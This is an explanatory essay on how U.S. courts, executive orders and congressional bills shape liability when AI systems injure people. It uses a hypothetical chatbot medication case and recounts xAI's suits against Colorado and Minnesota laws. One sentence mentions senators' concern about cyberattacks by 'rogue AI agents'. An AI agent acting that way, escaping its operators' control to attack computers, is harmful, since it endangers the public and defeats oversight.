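# How much courts will shape AI liability when the White House and Congress signal what they want

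## Who decides who pays when an AI system causes harm?

Liability is legal responsibility for a harm, which in practice mostly means having to pay the person who suffered it. When an AI system causes the harm, payment might fall to the developer (the company that built and trained the model), the deployer (the business or person that put it to use) or sometimes the user. If none of them has to pay, the injured person bears the cost. The United States has no general statute that decides who pays when AI causes harm, so judges and juries decide one lawsuit at a time, largely with rules that earlier judges made for cars, drugs and machinery.

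The political branches of the federal government, meaning Congress and the president with the executive agencies, have opinions about who should pay. A signal here is a statement or act by one of these branches that shows the outcome it prefers without changing the law. The Trump administration's signals have favoured developers, while those from Congress conflict. How much these signals can influence liability depends a good deal on where injury law comes from, and most of it is not federal.

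### Negligence, defective products and who wrote the rules

A tort is a wrongful act or omission for which the victim can sue, usually for money. The most common kind is negligence. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), the person suing (the plaintiff) must ordinarily prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it, and by doing so caused an injury that the law recognises. To prove causation, the plaintiff must show that the injury would not have happened without the breach, and that the link between the two was direct enough that the defendant could reasonably have anticipated the injury.

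Under strict liability, a defendant can be liable without having been careless. Its main form is product liability, under which a person hurt by a defective product can recover from the commercial seller if the defect existed at the time of sale and caused the injury. One rationale is that a business can usually absorb or insure against the loss more easily than a customer can. The defect may be a manufacturing error in one unit, a missing warning, or a flaw in the design, which every unit shares. A defect in a chatbot would most naturally be a design defect, since a flaw in the model affects everyone who uses it.

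Judges developed most of these rules as common law, which builds up from decisions in individual cases. A legislature can override common law by enacting a valid statute. Courts and legislatures have both shaped product liability. Strict liability spread from the 1960s and made it much easier for injured people to recover compensation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Products Liability* (2014). From the 1980s, many state legislatures responded with laws that limited how much injured people could recover.

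By contrast, Congress wrote the statute that governs copyright, the other big source of AI lawsuits, and the U.S. Code's *Judiciary and Judicial Procedure* title bars state courts from hearing copyright claims.

### State courts, federal courts and precedent

Each state runs its own courts alongside the federal ones. In both systems, a trial court hears the evidence and an appeals court reviews the result for legal error. The federal system has 94 district courts for trials, 13 courts of appeals, and the Supreme Court, which can usually decline cases. Most personal-injury suits go to state courts, and U.S. Courts' *Comparing Federal & State Courts* describes those courts as the final arbiters of their own state's law.

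An injury suit can still end up in federal court, usually because the parties are citizens of different states and more than $75,000 is at stake, as the Eastern District of New York's *Should You File Your Case in Federal Court* explains. The federal judge then applies state law under the Erie doctrine. APU Edge describes the federal court in that position as a proxy for a state court.

A precedent is binding, meaning lower courts must follow it, when it comes from a higher court in the same system on the same body of law. Any other precedent is persuasive, meaning a judge may follow it if the reasoning is convincing. In May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal trial judge in Florida let product liability claims go ahead against the maker of the chatbot service Character.AI. A Bloomberg Government commentary, *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability*,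 called the ruling "a complete game-changer". It may prove to be one, but only by persuading other judges, because a trial judge's decision binds no other judge and a federal reading of Florida tort law does not bind Florida's own courts.

In autumn 2026, at a Federal Bar Association discussion of how the country will regulate AI, Chief Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the federal trial court for northern California asked whether Congress's "inability to pass laws" would leave it to the courts "to figure out how we're going to do this" (Law360, *Federal Bar Discussion Looks At Courts' Role In Regulating AI*). She had become chief judge in July (Daily Journal, *Gonzalez Rogers is named chief judge of Northern District*, 2026). Her court covers San Francisco and Silicon Valley, and Jamison and Chelle (2026) point out in *America's AI Rules Are Being Written in Courtrooms* that AI cases cluster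 in California and New York, which gives a few courts outsized influence.

Her question fits copyright well, where Congress could amend its own statute and has not. It fits injuries less well. Courts, mostly state courts, already decided who pays for accidents before chatbots existed, so Congress's silence does not give them a new role.

### One invented claim, from complaint to appeal

In a hypothetical case, Paul Hadley, an Oregon resident with chronic kidney disease, mentions his condition to the assistant in his pharmacy chain's app. A week later he asks the same assistant what to take for back pain, and it recommends ibuprofen four times a day, which can severely damage weak kidneys. Hadley ends up on dialysis with $180,000 in medical bills. The deployer is the pharmacy chain, a Texas company, and the model's developer is in California.

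The case begins when Hadley's lawyer files a complaint, which sets out the facts and the legal claims. Hadley sues the chain for negligence and the developer for product liability, arguing that a soundly designed system would have checked the illness he had mentioned before suggesting a drug. Legislatures can shape both claims before he files. Oregon's can set the deadline for suing, limit the damages, or write duties specific to AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence in Health* (2026) notes that several states already require operators of companion chatbots to keep a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts.

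Congress could displace the state law Hadley relies on, or it could strengthen his position. A bipartisan House draft from June would displace state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Whether such a law would reach an ordinary negligence claim depends on its wording. A House Democrat's draft would instead make it easier to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. More liability proposals may follow in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers after the midterms, as EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) reports. These are drafts and plans, so they signal what some lawmakers want but do not change the law that applies to Hadley.

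He files in an Oregon state court. The defendants come from other states and the amount in dispute exceeds $75,000, so they move the case to federal court. Oregon law still governs, but a federal judge now hears the case. States choose their judges by election, appointment or a mix of the two, whereas presidents nominate federal judges and the Senate confirms them, typically for life. A president's influence on the case at this point may therefore come from a nomination made decades ago.

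Hadley might also ask for a preliminary injunction, an order that blocks conduct or the enforcement of a law while a case is pending. Judges grant one when the plaintiff will probably win and faces harm that money cannot repair later. He probably wouldn't get one, because his injury has already happened.

Next the defendants file a motion to dismiss, which asks the judge to end the case even if every fact in the complaint is true. The developer argues that its model is a service or speech, not a product. Many courts have historically limited product liability to tangible things, but the Congressional Research Service describes more recent decisions that extend it to mass-marketed software when the harm comes from design features under the developer's control. Oregon's legislature could settle the question by statute.

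Both companies also plead preemption, meaning that valid federal law displaces state law. Adkins, Pepper and Sykes (2023), in *Federal Preemption*, distinguish two forms. Express preemption rests on explicit words in a federal statute or regulation. Implied preemption rests on a statute's structure and purpose, and it can arise when federal rules fill a whole field, when a company cannot obey both sets of rules, or when the state rule obstructs what Congress was trying to do. Small differences in a statute can decide a case. In suits over insurers' use of algorithms and AI to deny coverage, two federal trial courts held that the Medicare statute displaced patients' state consumer-protection claims but not a claim for breach of contract. Another court let similar consumer-protection claims proceed because the federal law on employer health plans did not displace them.

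Courts are supposed to decide this question by looking to Congress's purpose, but the Supreme Court has been inconsistent about how to find it. Sometimes it presumes that Congress did not mean to override the states' traditional powers, and sometimes it ignores that presumption. A judge in Hadley's case would therefore have some room for choice, and a signal from the White House or Congress could influence that choice.

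The executive branch can also influence who pays. A valid agency regulation can preempt state law. The Food and Drug Administration decides which health chatbots to regulate as medical devices, and it admits that the distinction has confused people. The Justice Department can give the judge its views even though the government is not a party to the case. The president's December 2025 order on state AI laws is weaker than a regulation. According to *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape*, a note from the law firm Baker Botts, the order does not preempt or invalidate anything. It set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. If Hadley relied on an Oregon AI statute, such a suit could leave him without it, but the order provides no obvious way to challenge the common law of negligence.

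If the claim survives, each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath in discovery, and the developer's internal test results become evidence. Experts then argue about whether the ibuprofen destroyed Hadley's kidneys or the disease would have destroyed them anyway. Before the jury hears an expert, a federal rule of evidence requires the judge to decide whether the expert's method is sound enough. Congress can rewrite that rule and the one that governs class actions, so it could make every case like Hadley's harder or easier to win without changing tort law.

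The defendants now ask for summary judgment, a ruling without trial because the facts that matter are not in dispute. If the experts really disagree about those facts, the judge refuses, and a jury hears the case. The jury may award Hadley his medical costs, compensation for pain and suffering, and, if the conduct was egregious, punitive damages. A state cap may then reduce the total. Congress might be able to abolish juries in state-court tort suits. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Tort Reform Legislation* rates the argument for that power as strong but uncertain.

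The loser appeals to a federal court of appeals, where three judges, all appointed by presidents, look for legal error. Outsiders with an interest in the case, including the government, can file arguments called amicus briefs. If Hadley's case had stayed in the Oregon courts, the state's supreme court would have had the last word on Oregon law, and the U.S. Supreme Court could have stepped in only on a federal question such as preemption. After the appeals, a legislature can still pass a statute, called an override, that reverses the ruling's effect, though usually only for later plaintiffs.

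### What counts as an independent venue

Once Hadley has sued, a president has few formal ways to change the result. Congress has many, but it must first pass a law. It is harder to say whether their wishes influence judges without a law. A court is an "independent venue" if its outcomes do not change with what the political branches want.

The question is whether courts respond to what the White House and Congress want, apart from the laws they enact. If Congress passes a law barring claims like Hadley's and the judge dismisses the suit, the judge has followed the law and the court is no less independent for it. Testing for political influence would mean keeping the facts, statutes and precedents the same, changing only who holds power in Washington and what they have said, and seeing whether Hadley's result changes. Nobody can do this with a single case, so the evidence has to come from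 comparing many.

Courts that act independently of the White House and Congress can still rule for AI developers. In March 2026 Anthropic sued after the government labelled it a "supply chain risk", and a federal judge in San Francisco granted the company a preliminary injunction. The label followed Anthropic's refusal to change its usage restrictions, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation suit over a false statement in ChatGPT's output, a Georgia court also ruled for the developer. Jamison and Chelle summarise the grounds as context, disclaimers and the lack of actual malice, the heightened fault that some defamation plaintiffs must prove. These are ordinary grounds in defamation law, so there is little reason to attribute the ruling to White House influence.

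A developer's win is therefore ambiguous evidence that a court is following political signals. *Don't Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI* (Wilf-Townsend, 2026) argues that slow litigation favours whatever has become entrenched in the meantime, because judges hesitate to upend an industry on which so much money now depends. The argument is plausible, but it is an inference about judges' motives. If it is right, courts could side with developers repeatedly without caring what any president wants, and a tally of wins could not distinguish this from political deference.

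The record needs to be measured in three ways, because a count of who won is not enough. One is the direction of rulings, taking into account the stage of each case. A judge who denies a motion to dismiss has only let the plaintiff continue, and as of August 2026 the health-related AI suits that the Congressional Research Service surveyed had generally produced no findings on the merits.

Even a large settlement can be small relative to a developer's revenue. The $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay authors in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a copyright class action over pirated books, equals about two months of the company's sales at the rate of late 2025, and about four weeks' worth at the rate of March 2026, based on revenue figures in Wilf-Townsend's article. *AI Tort Liability* (MacKenzie, 2026), an essay by a retired judge, argues that the threat of suits also makes companies test, document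 and redesign before any legislature acts. It supports this mostly by analogy with cars, drugs and tobacco, so the evidence to look for in AI is a product that changed because of a lawsuit.

The remaining measure is whether a ruling lasts. An appeals court can reverse it, and a legislature can override it. A settlement can end the case before a higher court sets a binding precedent. The ruling may also come late. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023, and by May 2026 the case had more than 1,300 docket entries and the trial court was still far from a decision.

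## What have the White House and Congress said they want?

The Trump administration has said in three executive orders and one set of recommendations to Congress that it wants AI developers to be lightly regulated. The orders do not mention negligence, product liability or compensation for injured people. They address regulation, especially by the states, but most injury law is also state law. How far the administration's wishes would affect a suit like that of Paul Hadley, the hypothetical kidney patient who followed a chatbot's advice, therefore depends on the wording of these documents, some of which helps him.

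### Three orders and a Framework

Trump signed the earliest order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), on January 23, 2025. It makes "global AI dominance" federal policy and tells officials to find and undo any actions taken under President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety that stand in the way of that goal. The order would be of very little use to a judge in an injury case.

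The order of December 11, 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), targets state AI laws. In it, Trump argues that AI companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation" and calls for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The only state law he singles out is Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which was written specifically for AI. Most of the order is instructions to officials. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to list "onerous" state AI laws, and states with laws on the list were to lose part of their federal broadband money. It told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules. The order also called for the task force that sues states over their AI laws.

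Trump also told two advisers to draft a recommendation for Congress. He barred them from proposing to override otherwise lawful state AI laws on child safety, data centres or the states' own use of AI. The White House's *National Policy Framework* (2026) followed on March 20.

In the Framework, the White House asks Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens" and to stop states from regulating AI development. States could still enforce "laws of general applicability against AI developers and users". Negligence and product liability fit that description well, since the same rules cover pharmacists, cars and ladders, so on the natural reading Hadley could still sue both companies. The phrase is open to some argument because it refers to states enforcing laws and Hadley is a private person asking for money, but the White House does not ask Congress to end suits like his.

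Developers get their clearest protection when someone else misuses their models. The White House wants to stop states from acting to "penalize AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct" involving those models. Suppose a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's computers, and patients who missed their operations sue the developer. A state fine would plainly be a penalty, but damages paid to the patients would much less obviously be one. The law-firm blog Alston Privacy found it unclear whether the White House meant to block such claims. Hadley's case does not raise this question, because nobody broke the law between the chatbot's advice and his injury.

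On child safety, the White House asks Congress to require features that reduce the risk of self-harm and sexual exploitation among minors, and to avoid "open-ended liability, that could give rise to excessive litigation". So it accepts a duty to protect children but is wary of letting lawsuits enforce it. The protection for state child-safety law looks narrower than it did in December. Trump told his advisers then to spare AI laws on child safety, whereas the March Framework mostly refers to generally applicable laws that protect children. The December wording clearly covers a state statute on companion chatbots, but the March wording might not.

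The White House treats copyright differently. In the Framework, it says it believes developers may lawfully train their models on copyrighted works, but it acknowledges that others disagree and supports letting the courts decide. It also asks Congress not to do anything that would affect the courts' decision on fair use, the defence that permits some unlicensed copying. This deference to the courts is not entirely neutral, because the White House has said which outcome it prefers while asking the only branch that can rewrite the copyright statute to stay out.

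Trump signed the remaining order on June 2, 2026, two weeks after postponing it over concerns that it might stifle innovation, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026). The order invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before wider release. A clause in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) bars reading this scheme as a mandatory licence. Another section tells the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI, including AI agents, to break into computers. Like the Framework, this section places the blame on the person who misuses a model.

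Ten days later, however, the administration used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice meant withdrawing the model from the public. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, called this a de facto licensing regime (Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*). He also reports that senior officials had begun talking about balancing innovation and safety, after months of dismissing concerns about AI and national security. The episode shows that the administration will restrain a developer when it sees a security threat. But neither this nor its other departures from its light-touch line made it easier for an injured person to recover money, so the executive signal on liability has been fairly consistent.

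### What the bills would do to injury claims

Congress has sent no such consistent signal, and the split does not follow party lines. In summer 2025 Republicans tried to pass a moratorium that, according to Bullock, would have preempted all state AI laws that were not generally applicable and replaced them with essentially nothing. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft that would have set up federal safety rules and audits for the largest developers. In return, states could not have enforced any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model" for three years. *The Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) defines development as what happens before a model's release, including the choice of training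 objectives. According to Roll Call, Trahan's office expected the clause to displace California's law on disclosing training data, along with frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. Bullock thinks a court would probably read the clause more broadly, and he notes that "specifically regulating" appears in no existing preemption statute, so there is no firm precedent to consult.

The same section says that nothing in it "abridges or alters any remedy existing under the common law of any State". This produces an odd result in Hadley's case. The draft would probably displace an Oregon statute requiring developers to train health models to check a patient's known illnesses, but an Oregon jury's verdict that the model was defective because the developer had not trained it that way would stand.

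A clause like this does not always protect tort claims. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court held that a federal car-safety regulation implicitly preempted a tort claim despite a similar clause in the statute. An AI developer could argue that any safety rules the Commerce Department wrote do the same. That argument would be harder to make under the June draft, whose clause directly protects common-law remedies.

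The draft gave immunity to one group, the licensed auditors who would check developers' safety practices. If a model they had audited caused a catastrophe, victims could sue them only in federal court and only for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. An auditor who had followed the rules could not be guilty of wilful misconduct. The drafters borrowed their definition of that term from a federal law that shields makers of emergency medical products, and the June text still contained a stray reference to a "covered countermeasure administered to" the victim. The draft gave developers no immunity, though its drafters evidently knew how to write one.

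On July 23 the same six sponsors introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act, which was still in committee in September according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Its preemption is much narrower. States could not add obligations on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists what the states would keep, including generally applicable laws, rules on use and deployment, and laws protecting minors. The summary does not mention the common law, which would have to count as generally applicable law to survive. It very likely would, but the June wording was safer for plaintiffs.

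*The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) keeps auditors' immunity. It also lets the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and makes this the only way the government, including the president, may restrict a model on that ground. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to a billion dollars in property damage, in one incident. What happened to Hadley falls far below that threshold.

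Senate negotiators have discussed a bill that would go further. In September, Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz, and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were drafting legislation that would give developers a duty to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block the release of unsafe models and would override state AI laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays these details from Reuters' reporting, and the senators had not published any text at the time. "Duty of care" is a term from negligence law, but a duty in a federal statute does not necessarily give injured people a right to sue. If only the government can enforce the duty, and the bill also overrides state tort law, plaintiffs could end up worse off than they are now.

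Other proposals would increase developers' liability, and several come from Republicans. In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers under federal law. In March 2026, two days before the Framework appeared, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a draft called the Trump America AI Act. According to Alston Privacy, it would establish that training on copyrighted works is not fair use, although the White House wants Congress to leave that question alone. It would also repeal Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post.

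On September 30 several senators of both parties pushed for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models when someone misuses them. They argued that the threat of liability would give companies more reason to stop cyberattacks by rogue AI agents, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. This conflicts directly with the Framework, in which the White House wants developers shielded from penalties for other people's crimes. A week later a House Democrat circulated the draft that would make it easier to sue developers. Law360 reported that on the same day the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released her own framework on catastrophic risk. On November 19 the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) announced the outline of the SAFE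 AI Act.

| Proposal | Form | Would common-law injury claims survive? |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act, September 2025 | Senate bill | Yes, unless state law conflicts with the new federal claim |
| Blackburn's draft, March 2026 | Discussion draft | Yes; Mondaq's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* describes an express exception for common law |
| Obernolte-Trahan draft, June 2026 | Discussion draft | Yes, expressly, except most claims against auditors |
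| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | House bill in committee | Very likely, as generally applicable law, except most claims against auditors |
| Senate duty-of-care bill, September 2026 | Negotiations, no published text in September | Unknown |
| Senators' push on rogue AI, September 2026 | Public call for liability | Unknown, though the aim is more liability |
| House Democrat's draft, October 2026 | Draft | The aim is to make suits easier |
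| SAFE AI Act, November 2026 | Outline | Depends on statutory text still to come |

Even the sponsors of bills to override state AI laws have mostly left ordinary injury suits alone. The main fight in Congress is over state safety and transparency statutes, so a developer in a tort case can draw less support from Congress's signals than the word "preemption" suggests.

### What changes in January 2027

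Pending bills will expire when the current Congress ends in early January, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, as EconoTimes reported after the November midterms. Thune will no longer be majority leader, and Cruz will no longer chair his committee. Because the majority decides which bills get hearings and votes, proposals that make it easier to sue developers will have a better chance of reaching the floor.

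These bills would be hard to pass. Trump remains president until January 2029, and overriding his veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which would need many Republican votes. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate, so the White House cannot get preemption without Democrats. Trahan's bill shows that some Democrats will accept a limited version in exchange for federal oversight, so a bargain is possible. But neither her party's leaders nor Obernolte's appear to support it, in Bullock's assessment.

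The change in the Senate also reaches the courts directly. A Democratic majority can refuse to confirm Trump's nominees for federal judgeships.

### What each signal costs and how far it binds

A signal is better evidence of what politicians will do when they had to give something up to send it. A signal that changes the law matters to a lawsuit even if they gave up nothing.

Statements such as the Framework, outlines, press releases and discussion drafts bind nobody and carry the least political risk, though some are riskier than others. Before Trahan released her discussion draft, a safety group had begun an advertising campaign in Massachusetts urging her to oppose a ban on state AI laws. She released it anyway, so her support for preemption is better evidence of a settled view than a sentence in a press release would be.

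Guidance, meaning executive orders and the policy statements that agencies issue under them, binds officials but not courts. All three of Trump's AI orders end with a clause stating that they create no right that anyone can enforce against the government. The December order still has some practical force because it tells agencies to consider making certain grants conditional on states promising not to enforce their AI laws. That puts pressure on governors and legislators, but not on a judge hearing a negligence suit.

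Litigation is riskier, because the government can lose publicly and leave behind a precedent it dislikes. The Justice Department took that risk when it intervened in the developer xAI's suit against Colorado's discrimination law, a move that the law firm Pillsbury (2026) linked to the December order. The department can also file a statement of interest giving its view in a private suit, but the judge is free to disagree.

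A statute is the hardest of the four signals to send and the only one that binds judges by itself. Dozens of AI bills were before the two chambers in September (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Eleven had cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By then, members of both parties were publicly urging House leaders to act (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*). By early December, Congress had still passed no law on who pays when an AI system injures someone.

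Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in 2025. The law makes it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes without consent and requires platforms to remove them. In January 2026 the Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims sue people who knowingly make or spread the images, according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026).

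## Can a president change AI liability without Congress?

A president cannot easily protect AI developers from injury suits without Congress. The Constitution places itself, treaties, and federal laws made under its authority above state law. An executive order binds federal officials, but it can bind other people only if Congress or the Constitution has given the president that power, and no statute gives Trump such power over state injury law. His December 2025 order on state AI laws therefore works through officials, who can sue states, attach conditions to federal money, or use their agencies' powers. The government can also use its power as a buyer.

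### Why an order cannot displace state injury law

In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a president could not turn a duty under international law into law for state courts without Congress. José Medellín was a Mexican citizen on death row in Texas, and the police who arrested him had not told him that he could contact the Mexican consulate, as a treaty required. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had to reconsider his case and those of about fifty other Mexicans, and President George W. Bush instructed state courts to comply. The Texas courts refused because state law barred Medellín from raising the issue so late. The Supreme Court backed them by six votes to three, although the majority accepted that the country had a duty under international law. Trump would have a much weaker argument than Bush, who was trying to keep a promise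 the country had made by treaty, because Trump's AI orders express only a policy preference.

The majority relied on a 1952 opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who thought a president's power was strongest when Congress has authorised the act, uncertain when Congress is silent, and weakest when Congress is opposed. Congress has enacted nothing on AI injuries, so Trump's power is uncertain at best. The Senate's 99 to 1 vote against a moratorium on state AI laws weakens his case a little, though judges are wary of reading much into failed proposals.

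The best precedent for the White House is probably *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003). California had ordered insurers to disclose policies sold in Europe around the time of the Holocaust. The Court held, five to four, that presidential agreements with Germany and other countries displaced the state law. Government lawyers could argue that AI is also a matter of foreign policy, since Trump's stated aim is global dominance in the technology. But *Garamendi* involved agreements with foreign governments to settle claims, which presidents had long made with Congress's acquiescence, and the *Medellín* majority confined such cases to that narrow setting. Applying those cases to Paul Hadley's suit over a chatbot's advice about ibuprofen would be a stretch.

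### Suing the states

On January 9, 2026, the Attorney General set up the AI Litigation Task Force that Trump had ordered. According to the memo, the Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), its "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws that are inconsistent with Trump's policy. Its members include lawyers from the Solicitor General's office, which argues the government's cases in the Supreme Court. (In November the department created a separate task force to police the misuse of AI, as Dille (2026), in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*, reported.)

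A judge cannot strike down a state law just because it conflicts with the president's policy. The memo lists the grounds the lawyers may use: that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is "otherwise unlawful". The preemption argument is weak for now because there are few federal AI regulations for a state law to conflict with.

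The commerce argument against state laws has looked weaker since *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). The Constitution lets Congress regulate trade between states, and courts have long inferred that states may not interfere with that trade too much even when Congress has not acted. California had banned the sale of pork from farms that keep breeding pigs in very small pens. Most of the pork Californians eat comes from other states, so farmers there had to rebuild their barns or lose those customers. The industry argued that a state may not control business outside its borders in this way, but none of the nine justices accepted a general rule against state laws with large effects elsewhere.

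AI developers similarly complain that a state's rule on training a model changes the product for users everywhere, and the same answer now applies to them. They can still argue that the rule's burden on trade clearly exceeds its local benefits, which lets courts strike down even a law that does not discriminate against outsiders. The pork producers lost on this point by only one vote. The majority disagreed about why, and five justices thought the producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden, so a developer with good evidence of cost might do better. Still, the argument would be hard to use against injury law. If a state could not make a national manufacturer choose between redesigning a product and paying for injuries, product liability for cars would be unconstitutional too.

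### Colorado: a pause by agreement

The Justice Department has taken sides in two suits against state AI laws, both brought by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. The earlier one, *xAI v. Weiser*, concerned Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI systems, which required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and loans. The law was due to take effect on June 30, 2026, and on April 9 xAI sued the state's attorney general, Phil Weiser. It claimed the law compelled speech, burdened interstate commerce, was too vague, and violated the Equal Protection Clause, which restricts government discrimination.

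The Justice Department intervened on April 24, in what LawFuel describes as the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law. According to Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026) in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, the government argued only equal protection. It said the law compelled discrimination because developers could be liable when a model's results differed between groups, and would have to adjust outputs by race or sex to avoid liability. It said the law also authorised discrimination by exempting systems whose sole purpose was to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

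The government did not argue preemption or interstate commerce, the two grounds the Attorney General named in January. *Pork Producers* and the shortage of federal rules may explain that. The Justice Department's press statement did not mention the Task Force, although LexBlog describes the department as acting through it. Harmeet Dhillon, the assistant attorney general, accused Colorado of making companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology", according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). An argument based on race and sex would not help defeat Hadley's negligence claim, which depends on neither.

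No judge has ruled on the government's argument. On April 27 a magistrate judge approved a deal between xAI and Weiser at both sides' request, though McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* calls this an order "blocking" the state. xAI agreed to wait to seek a preliminary injunction until Colorado had adopted final rules under the old law or any replacement, and would then have 28 days to file. Weiser agreed not to enforce the old law until 14 days after the judge ruled on that motion.

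Legislators introduced a replacement four days later, and it passed the House 57 to 6 and the Senate 34 to 1. Governor Jared Polis signed it on May 14. The new law drops the impact assessments and the duty to prevent discriminatory results. Companies must still tell people when an automated system helps make an important decision about them, explain a bad outcome within 30 days, and offer human review.

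The law also divides fault between developer and deployer according to whether the deployer used the system as intended and whether the developer documented it properly. It bans contracts that shift the cost in ways that conflict with this division. It also bans joint and several liability, under which a victim can collect the whole sum from either company. If one company has gone bankrupt, a victim may therefore be unable to recover that company's share from the other.

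The new law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. The privacy group EPIC thinks the replacement could make some or all of the suit's claims moot, while the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warned in May that the litigation could delay the new law. Weiser's office was still holding a hearing on draft rules on October 26 (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce), so xAI's 28 days had not started. The January date still stood on November 20 (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*).

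### Minnesota: an appeals court order without reasons

Minnesota's law is closer to injury law. It bars website operators, software developers and others from letting users make realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate body parts that the original photo does not show. The state can seek penalties of up to $500,000, and victims can sue for damages. Only one legislator voted against it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026).

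xAI sued the state's attorney general, Keith Ellison, on July 27, days before the law took effect on August 1. It argued that the law was an overbroad restriction on speech. The timeline in AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* shows that the judge refused an emergency order on July 31, because xAI had waited nearly three months after the law was signed. In the week of August 19, when the judge held a hearing, the Justice Department filed a statement of interest supporting xAI, as reported in Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026).

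Judge Donovan Frank denied xAI a preliminary injunction on September 4. He found that xAI had been too slow and had not shown irreparable harm, and that the balance of harms favoured the state "steeply". He did not discuss whether the law was constitutional. The government had supported xAI, but the ruling is weak evidence that its view of the law failed to persuade Frank, because he did not need to consider that view to decide the motion.

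xAI appealed the same day. On October 2 the federal appeals court for the region, the Eighth Circuit, blocked the law while the appeal continues, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons. Judges ordinarily grant this kind of relief only when they think the appeal has a fair chance, so it is a good sign for xAI. But the First Amendment argument belongs to xAI, which could have made it under any president, and an unexplained order gives no way to tell whether the Justice Department's support made a difference.

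The order may also protect xAI less than it seems to. An injunction ordinarily binds the parties and the people acting with them, and the defendant here is Ellison. If someone used xAI's software to alter a woman's photo, she could probably still sue the company for damages, and xAI would have to raise its First Amendment defence separately in that case.

The same problem would be worse if the Task Force sued a state over its negligence law. Hadley enforces Oregon's negligence rules by suing, and an Oregon jury applies them. The state's attorney general does not enforce them, so the Task Force would have no obvious official to sue.

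### Federal money

Trump's December order also threatens states' broadband money and other grants. The broadband threat depends on the Commerce Department's list of "onerous" state AI laws. The list was due by March 11, but the department had not published it by late April, according to Cooper and colleagues.

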